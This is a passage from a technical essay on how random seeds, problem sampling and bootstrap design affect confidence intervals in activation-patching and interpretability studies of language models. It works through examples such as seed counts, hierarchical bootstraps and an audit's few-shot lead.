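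They were more careful with their main results, drawing 20 completions for each of the five pairs and treating the pair as the independent unit. Patching the newline token in Gemma-3-27B had a peak success rate of 63%, with an interval of 48% to 78% from resampling pairs. A Wilson interval on 100 independent completions would have been narrower, at 53% to 72%, because it ignores the real differences between pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. But in the experiments that patched all layers at once, they went back to Wilson intervals on 100 completions, which are too narrow because they ignore those differences.

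Problems can also duplicate each other even when each is run only once. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on a version of GSM8K with many variants generated from each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates.

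### 1.62 million trials and ten positions

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues patched one group of attention heads with activations from a run with the vector at position i, and a second group with activations from a run with the vector at position j, to see which position the model would name. The experiment covered 90 ordered pairs of positions, 100 concepts, 30 prompts and six ways of labelling the positions, for a total of 1.62 million trials.

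Qwen3-4B named position j in 38.0% of trials. Zou and colleagues print two intervals for this rate:

- Wilson interval over trials: 37.9% to 38.1%
- Bootstrap over the ten values of i: 32.3% to 42.6%

Each bootstrap resample drew ten positions with replacement and kept all nine pairs for each. The resulting interval is about as wide as one from 340 independent trials. The Wilson interval measures how much the rate would vary if the trials were 1.62 million independent coin flips, which few readers would want to know.

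Zou and colleagues call the bootstrap interval deliberately conservative, but it holds the prompts, the concepts and the six labelling schemes fixed. The rate was 28.0% with the positions labelled by digits in order, which is below the bootstrap interval, and 43.1% with letters in order, which is above it. The main conclusion still holds, because the model named position i in only 2.9% of trials, and the bootstrap interval for that rate ends at 3.7%.

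### Averaging within problems or resampling both

The simplest correct analysis is to first average the results across seeds within each problem. Suppose the clean patch recovers a problem and noise recovers it with one seed out of three. The difference for that problem is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Repeating this for all 100 problems gives 100 differences, which can be analysed as a single sample with a t-based interval or an ordinary paired bootstrap. Miller recommends this approach for repeated answers to benchmark questions, and Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared methods by bootstrapping one difference per problem.

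The interval accounts for variation in both the problems and the noise if each problem gets fresh noise. When all the problems share the same three noise vectors, the interval leaves out the variation from the choice of vectors, so the conclusion applies only to those three.

To include variation between shared vectors, a researcher has to resample problems and seeds together.

1. Draw n problems with replacement.
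2. Draw m seeds with replacement, and use the same draw for every problem.
3. Average the results for the chosen problems and seeds, keeping the clean patch's result with its problem.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

If each problem has its own noise vectors, step 2 draws seeds separately within each chosen problem. This is called a hierarchical bootstrap because it resamples the larger units (problems) first, then the smaller units inside them (seeds).

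Leaving a level of variation out of the analysis can make the interval unreliable. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone apps, with 15 apps and eight tasks per app. Each task appeared in 27 configurations, which differed in things such as the data on the phone and the visual theme, and the agent attempted each configuration three times. They based the amount of variation at each level on real test results and ran 200 simulated experiments.

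| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Repeat runs only | 17% |
| Repeat runs and configurations | 56% |
| Repeat runs, configurations and tasks | 95% |

Tasks matter so much because their difficulty varies widely. Within an app, success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, which gives the overall score a standard error of roughly 25/√120, or 2.3 points. Treating all 9,720 attempts as independent would give 0.5 points. Problems in a patching study correspond to these tasks, so a bootstrap over seeds alone makes the same mistake as the bootstrap with 17% coverage.

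D'Oro and colleagues did not resample the 15 apps, because they chose them by hand and their claims concern only those apps. The same reasoning applies to Tai's two models.

An earlier proposal reaches the same goal with a formula. Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors, which add to the usual variance a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

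SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of results, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results within a group. When each problem is a group with the same number of seeds, the formula gives almost exactly the same standard error as first averaging over the seeds for each problem. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method relies on a normal approximation and a large number of groups. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues described earlier, its intervals contained the true value less often than they should have in small samples.

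### What a bootstrap over three seeds can show

Tai's bootstrap correctly resamples seeds as well as problems, but three seeds give it very little to resample.

In the Qwen few-shot audit, noise recovered 8, 9 and 11 problems across the three seeds. Resampling only the seeds means drawing three of these counts with replacement, which has 27 equally likely outcomes. The probability of drawing the lowest count three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the highest count. The interval therefore runs from the lowest result to the highest, 36.4% to 50.0%, whatever the middle result is.

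Such a nominal 95% interval contains the median of all possible seeds only 75% of the time. Each new seed has an even chance of landing above or below that median, so a quarter of the time all three land on the same side and the interval misses it. A t-based interval allows for the small number of seeds, and for these counts it runs from 25% to 60%, two and a half times as wide. It still estimates only the average over possible seeds on the same 22 problems and leaves out the variation between problems.

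Qiu shows that coverage falls as the number of independent units shrinks. On the 100 template-based problems, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a coding benchmark whose tasks come from software repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same data. Ma and Rui's study also has too few units, with five pairs of prompts. A bootstrap interval over five units is about 37% too narrow, and a t-based version of their 48% to 78% interval would be roughly 39% to 87%.

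To supply the missing variance, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot set of different questions and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage for single-attempt accuracy returned to between 93% and 98%, even with only ten templates. A patching study could similarly measure the spread between many noise vectors once, on a few problems, and use it in audits limited to three vectors. The researcher would have to assume that the spread is similar for the new problems, since three seeds are too few to check that.

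## When is a result from one seed stable enough to rely on?

Only one of Tai's audits found a clear advantage for the clean activation over noise. On 100 Llama3 few-shot problems, the clean patch recovered 70 and noise recovered 52, a lead of 18 points with an interval from +8 to +28. Tai calls the result a candidate because the noise came from a single seed and another seed might push the lower limit below zero. Tai plans to repeat the audit with more seeds. The other audits contain enough information for a rough test of whether changing the seed could have that effect.

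### How far would a new seed have to move the result?

The clean patch involves no random draw, so a new seed on the same 100 problems can change only the noise count. If the noise result rose eight points to 60%, the clean patch's lead would fall to ten points. With about 30 discordant pairs, as the published interval implies, the new interval would run from −0.6 to +20.6 points.

One seed can't show how much results vary between seeds, so we have to estimate that from another audit. The closest is Llama3 with the puzzle wrapper, which also has 100 problems. Noise recovered 40% to 45% over three seeds with a mean of 42.3%, so the counts were 40, 42 and 45, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The 52% in the few-shot audit also comes from a single seed, so the difference between it and the result from another seed has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.5, or 3.6 points. A gain of eight points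 is 2.2 times that. A gain of at least eight points would happen about 1% of the time if the 2.5 points were exactly right, and about 8% of the time using a t-distribution, which allows for having only three seeds.

This calculation assumes that seeds vary as much under the few-shot wrapper as under the puzzle wrapper, which the data don't guarantee. The standard deviation of 2.5 points is also very imprecise because it comes from only three seeds. If rates are normally distributed across seeds, its 95% interval is 1.3 to 15.8 points, so it is worth repeating the calculation with other standard deviations.

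| Assumed standard deviation between seeds | Chance of an 8-point gain, if exact | Chance, allowing for three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points (Llama3 puzzle) | 1% | 8% |
| 3.3 points (Qwen few-shot, scaled to 100 problems) | 4% | 11% |
| 5.0 points (the most possible with fresh noise for each problem) | 13% | – |
| 6.9 points (Qwen few-shot, not scaled) | 21% | 25% |

The Qwen few-shot audit had three seeds but only 22 problems. Its spread across seeds should shrink to 3.3 points on 100 problems if each seed's effect varies independently from problem to problem. It would shrink less if some noise vectors are better than others on every problem. The 5.0 points in the third row is √(0.52 × 0.48/100), which is an upper limit only if each problem had its own noise. Whether each problem did is unknown.

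A chance of roughly one in ten seems reasonable. It may be a little higher, because this audit is the only one of the four with a clear lead. A result that stands out is more likely to have been helped by luck, which here would be a weak draw of noise.

Tai's zero patch also recovered 52 of the 100 problems, so the clean patch leads it by the same 18 points, with the same interval. That result doesn't depend on a seed, so only the clean patch's lead over noise is in doubt.

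### Does the published interval already include the seed?

The interval covers variation between noise vectors if each problem had its own noise. If all the problems shared one noise vector, the interval leaves out any general advantage or disadvantage of that vector. We can include it by combining the interval's standard error with the standard deviation between vectors, which was estimated at 2.5 points in the puzzle audit. The interval from +8 to +28 implies a standard error of about 5.2 points, and √(5.2² + 2.5²) is 5.8, so the wider interval runs from 6.7 to 29.3 points. The lower limit would fall to zero if the standard deviation between vectors were 7.6 points, about three times the audit's estimate. Three seeds are too few to rule that out, but Tai's results show no sign of it.

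### What three, five or ten seeds can show

Suppose a researcher runs m seeds on the same problems and the rates have a standard deviation of s. A t-based interval for the average over all possible seeds extends t × s/√m on each side. An interval for the next seed's result is wider, extending t × s × √(1 + 1/m) on each side, because a single seed's result also varies around that average. The table uses s = 2.5 points and t values from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*.

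| Seeds | t | Average over seeds | Next seed | Chance that the next seed falls within the observed range | p-value if all seeds agree in sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | ±6.3 points | ±12.5 points | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.776 | ±3.1 points | ±7.7 points | 67% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.262 | ±1.8 points | ±6.0 points | 82% | 0.002 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the average, mostly because the critical t value falls quickly. Going from five to ten takes more additional runs and narrows the interval less.

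The fifth column doesn't depend on s or on a normal distribution. A new seed's result is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the sorted results, and it falls outside the observed range only if it comes first or last. The chance of falling inside is therefore (m − 1)/(m + 1), or slightly more if ties are possible. A fourth seed for the Llama3 puzzle audit would have about an even chance of falling outside 40% to 45%. A study needs 39 seeds for a 95% chance that the next one falls within the observed range.

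Agreement in sign across a few seeds is also weak evidence. The calculation is the same as for discordant pairs in the exact McNemar test, so five seeds that all agree give only p = 0.06. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports on image detectors trained with four seeds. Even a unanimous result from four seeds has p = 0.125, so the paper presents its intervals as descriptions of those four runs.

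A t-test can do better because it uses the size of the leads as well as their signs. If three seeds gave leads of 18, 16 and 13 points, the p-value would be about 0.009. However, it would apply only to the average lead over noise on those 100 problems, and it assumes that the leads are normally distributed, which three values are too few to check.

Researchers also can't combine p-values across seeds as if each seed were a separate study. Greenland and colleagues point out that five independent studies, each with p = 0.10, have a combined p-value of 0.01 by a standard formula. Five seeds run on the same problems share the sampling error from the choice of those problems, so the formula would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

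Small effects need many more seeds. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared two ways of resampling training data and repeated the comparison with 100 seeds. Several patterns that appeared in three of the seeds disappeared or reversed over all 100. In one comparison, the three seeds gave differences of −0.00041, +0.00012 and +0.00014, while the average difference over all 100 was 0.00003 (p = 0.61).

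*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends at least ten seeds and calls 30 comfortable. This advice suits simulations in which each seed produces a complete independent run. Running ten seeds on 22 patching problems would meet the guide's minimum, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

### New problems move the result more than new noise

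Repeating a study on new problems is usually a more important test than trying a new seed on the old ones.

Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a study is repeated at the same size and nothing has changed, the second estimate has an 83% chance, not 95%, of falling inside the first study's 95% interval. The interval's width reflects the error in one estimate. The second estimate has its own error, so the difference between the two has a standard error √2 times as large. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the first estimate, which equals 1.39 of the larger standard errors, and a normal variable falls within 1.39 standard errors of its mean 83% of the time.

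The chance that a second study's estimate falls inside the first study's interval depends on the size of the second study. If the first study has 100 problems and the second has 22, the chance is only about 59%.

According to *Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility* (2018), a project that repeated cancer biology experiments wrongly assumed that a new estimate should fall inside the original interval 95% of the time. A similar project in psychology recognized that the expected rate was lower than 95%, but only 41% of the new estimates fell inside the original intervals.

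*Prediction Interval* (2016) recommends a prediction interval for judging replications, because it allows for the errors of both studies. For two studies of the same size, the prediction interval is √2 times as wide as the confidence interval. For the Llama3 few-shot lead, the interval runs from about 4 to 32 points, so a repeat with 100 new problems could give a 5-point lead without contradicting the first study.

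The same reasoning gives the chance that the interval would again exclude zero in a repeat with new problems. With about 30 discordant pairs, the new lead would have to be at least 10.5 points. If nothing else is known about the true lead, the chance of that is about 85%, so the lower limit would fall below zero about 15% of the time. With new noise on the old problems, that would happen 1 to 8% of the time, based on the spread from the puzzle audit. Tai's concern about a new seed is reasonable, but the choice of the 100 problems is probably the larger risk.

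The Llama3 puzzle results show variation from both the choice of problems and the noise seed. The clean patch recovered 39 of 100 problems in the rerun and 45 of 100 in the audit. Tai's wording suggests that the two sets of problems don't overlap, but it isn't explicit. If they don't, the six-point gap comes from the choice of problems. On a single set of problems, the results from three noise seeds differed by up to five points.

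A six-point gap between two samples of 100 is unremarkable, because its standard error is 7.0 points. Each rate lies inside the other's Wilson interval, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −8 to +19 points.

Whether a repeat is "significant" is an even less reliable guide than whether it falls inside an interval. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. Both reach significance 64% of the time, and exactly one does 32% of the time. If a second few-shot audit found a lead of 9 points with an interval that included zero, the two audits would not contradict each other, because their leads would differ by 9 points with a standard error of about 7.5.

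### A random control that came out far too high

More seeds are most needed when all the problems share a single random choice. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested which attention heads models need to continue a repeated pattern of words. As a control, Xu switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In Pythia 1B, switching off one random set raised accuracy to 36.05%, from 4.05% with all heads working.

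Xu then tried eight more random sets on each of three models.

| Model | All heads working | First random set | Mean of eight more | Range of eight more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

For Pythia 1B, the first result was higher than all eight that followed, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation. The test had 2,000 sequences, so an accuracy of 8% has a standard error of only 0.6 points from the choice of sequences, but the standard deviation between random sets of heads was 8.2 points. Testing more sequences could not have revealed the problem, because every sequence used the same set of heads.

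Xu concludes that one seed is enough when the control's effect is small and in the expected direction, and that a large or surprising effect needs at least five. But this rule can miss instability. The first Pythia result was extreme enough to prompt more seeds, whereas a first result close to 4% would have passed the rule. It is safer to choose the number of seeds before seeing the result, based on whether one random choice affects every problem.

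Repeating a run with different seeds can also end up measuring only sampling error, which a formula can estimate from a single run. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), each of six seeds drew a different set of 200 evaluation problems, and the model solved 51, 48, 50, 40, 53 and 51 of them with greedy decoding. The success rates have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The binomial formula gives 3.0 points for samples of 200 at that rate, so the six seeds show no variation beyond what the choice of problems would produce. A Wilson interval from one run would have given nearly the same information about precision, though the additional problems made the average more accurate.

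### Retrained features and circuits

The result of patching a single sparse autoencoder feature depends on the seed used to train the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

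Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

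The unstable features are numerous, but they matter less to the model's predictions than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features and patched the autoencoder's reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also lay in a region of activation space that was similar across seeds, although each autoencoder divided the region differently. A patch on one unstable feature is therefore hard to reproduce, but a patch on the whole region might be more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test that directly.

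Some procedures are stable across seeds because they average over many random draws before giving an answer. *Certified Circuits* is the clearest example, with a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds and overlap above 0.95 even for the ten least stable image classes. The paper attributes this stability to leaving out any component that the method can't confidently include. However, a component close to the threshold for inclusion could still pass under one seed and fail under another. Much of the stability probably comes from the 1,000 random masks in every run, which leave very little randomness for the seed to change.

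### Retrained language models

Evidence on retraining whole models is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Training was generally very consistent, but a few runs were outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared retrained models' next-token probabilities. These diverged sharply partway through training and later grew more similar again only in the larger models.

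Large effects tend to survive a change of seed better than small ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter language model improves if it first trains on artificial sequences of nested brackets. The average gain on ordinary benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a study with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied the same kind of training in several languages and found unexpectedly high variance between three identical runs.

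Fine-tuning on small datasets can be even less stable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on the most variable task had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over five seeds (a variance of 18.2). No seed, including the popular choice of 42, was consistently better than the others.

Two networks with similar benchmark scores can compute their answers in different places. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models 50 times each and GPT-2 small five times. They compared attention heads by which tokens they attended to, and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from close to 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and similarity fell as prompts got longer.

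The residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, was more stable than the heads. Tai patches this stream rather than individual heads, so the finding is mildly encouraging. But similar activations don't guarantee that a patch would recover the same share of problems in a retrained model.

Xu trained a small model with six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, then tested causal effects directly by switching off heads. In the first network, switching off four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the second, Xu's search picked out four heads in the last two layers, and switching them off cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But switching off the same four first-layer heads as in the first network cut the second network's accuracy to 25%. The search had missed part of the second network's mechanism, and the two networks had more in common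 than the lists of heads showed.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually don't know whether it exists in a copy trained with another seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models have no retrained copies, and suggests families such as Pythia for the studies that need them, which it says not all do. Retrained copies are needed for a claim about how models with Llama3's design solve arithmetic, but not for a claim about how one copy of Llama3 responds to a patch.

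### Should the next run use a new seed or a new problem?

One run is enough for the clean, zero and cross-layer patches under greedy decoding. One seed is also enough for noise patches if every problem gets its own draw and the interval is clearly on one side of the relevant threshold. If all problems share one noise vector, one random set of heads or one trained autoencoder, the study needs several seeds. Five is a sensible minimum because the intervals from three seeds are so wide.

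Drawing fresh noise for every problem is the better design, since it usually takes no extra compute. Additional runs can go to more seeds or more problems. An extra seed on an existing problem takes one patched run, while a new problem takes more because most candidates fail to qualify. Tai's scan for the Llama3 puzzle audit needed 404 clean runs to find 100 problems, plus 303 corrupted runs if only the problems answered correctly went on to the next step. With two patched runs for each, a new problem takes about nine runs.

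The table applies these figures to the few-shot comparison, whose interval is currently ±10.1 points. It assumes that each problem gets fresh noise and that the seed spread from the puzzle audit and the puzzle wrapper's qualification rate also apply here.

| Extra runs | Spent on seeds | Spent on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 seeds on 100 problems: ±9.3 points | 1 seed on 122 problems: ±9.2 points |
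| 900 | 10 seeds on 100 problems: ±9.0 points | 1 seed on 199 problems: ±7.2 points |

With a small budget, adding seeds and adding problems work equally well. With a larger one, adding problems is clearly better, because even unlimited seeds would leave the interval at ±8.9 points. If a researcher already has spare qualifying problems, each needs only two patched runs, and 200 runs are enough to narrow the interval to ±7.2 points.

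The most useful follow-up to Tai's few-shot result would therefore be to run another 100 qualifying problems, with fresh noise for each, rather than more seeds on the first 100. This would test the result on both new noise and new problems.
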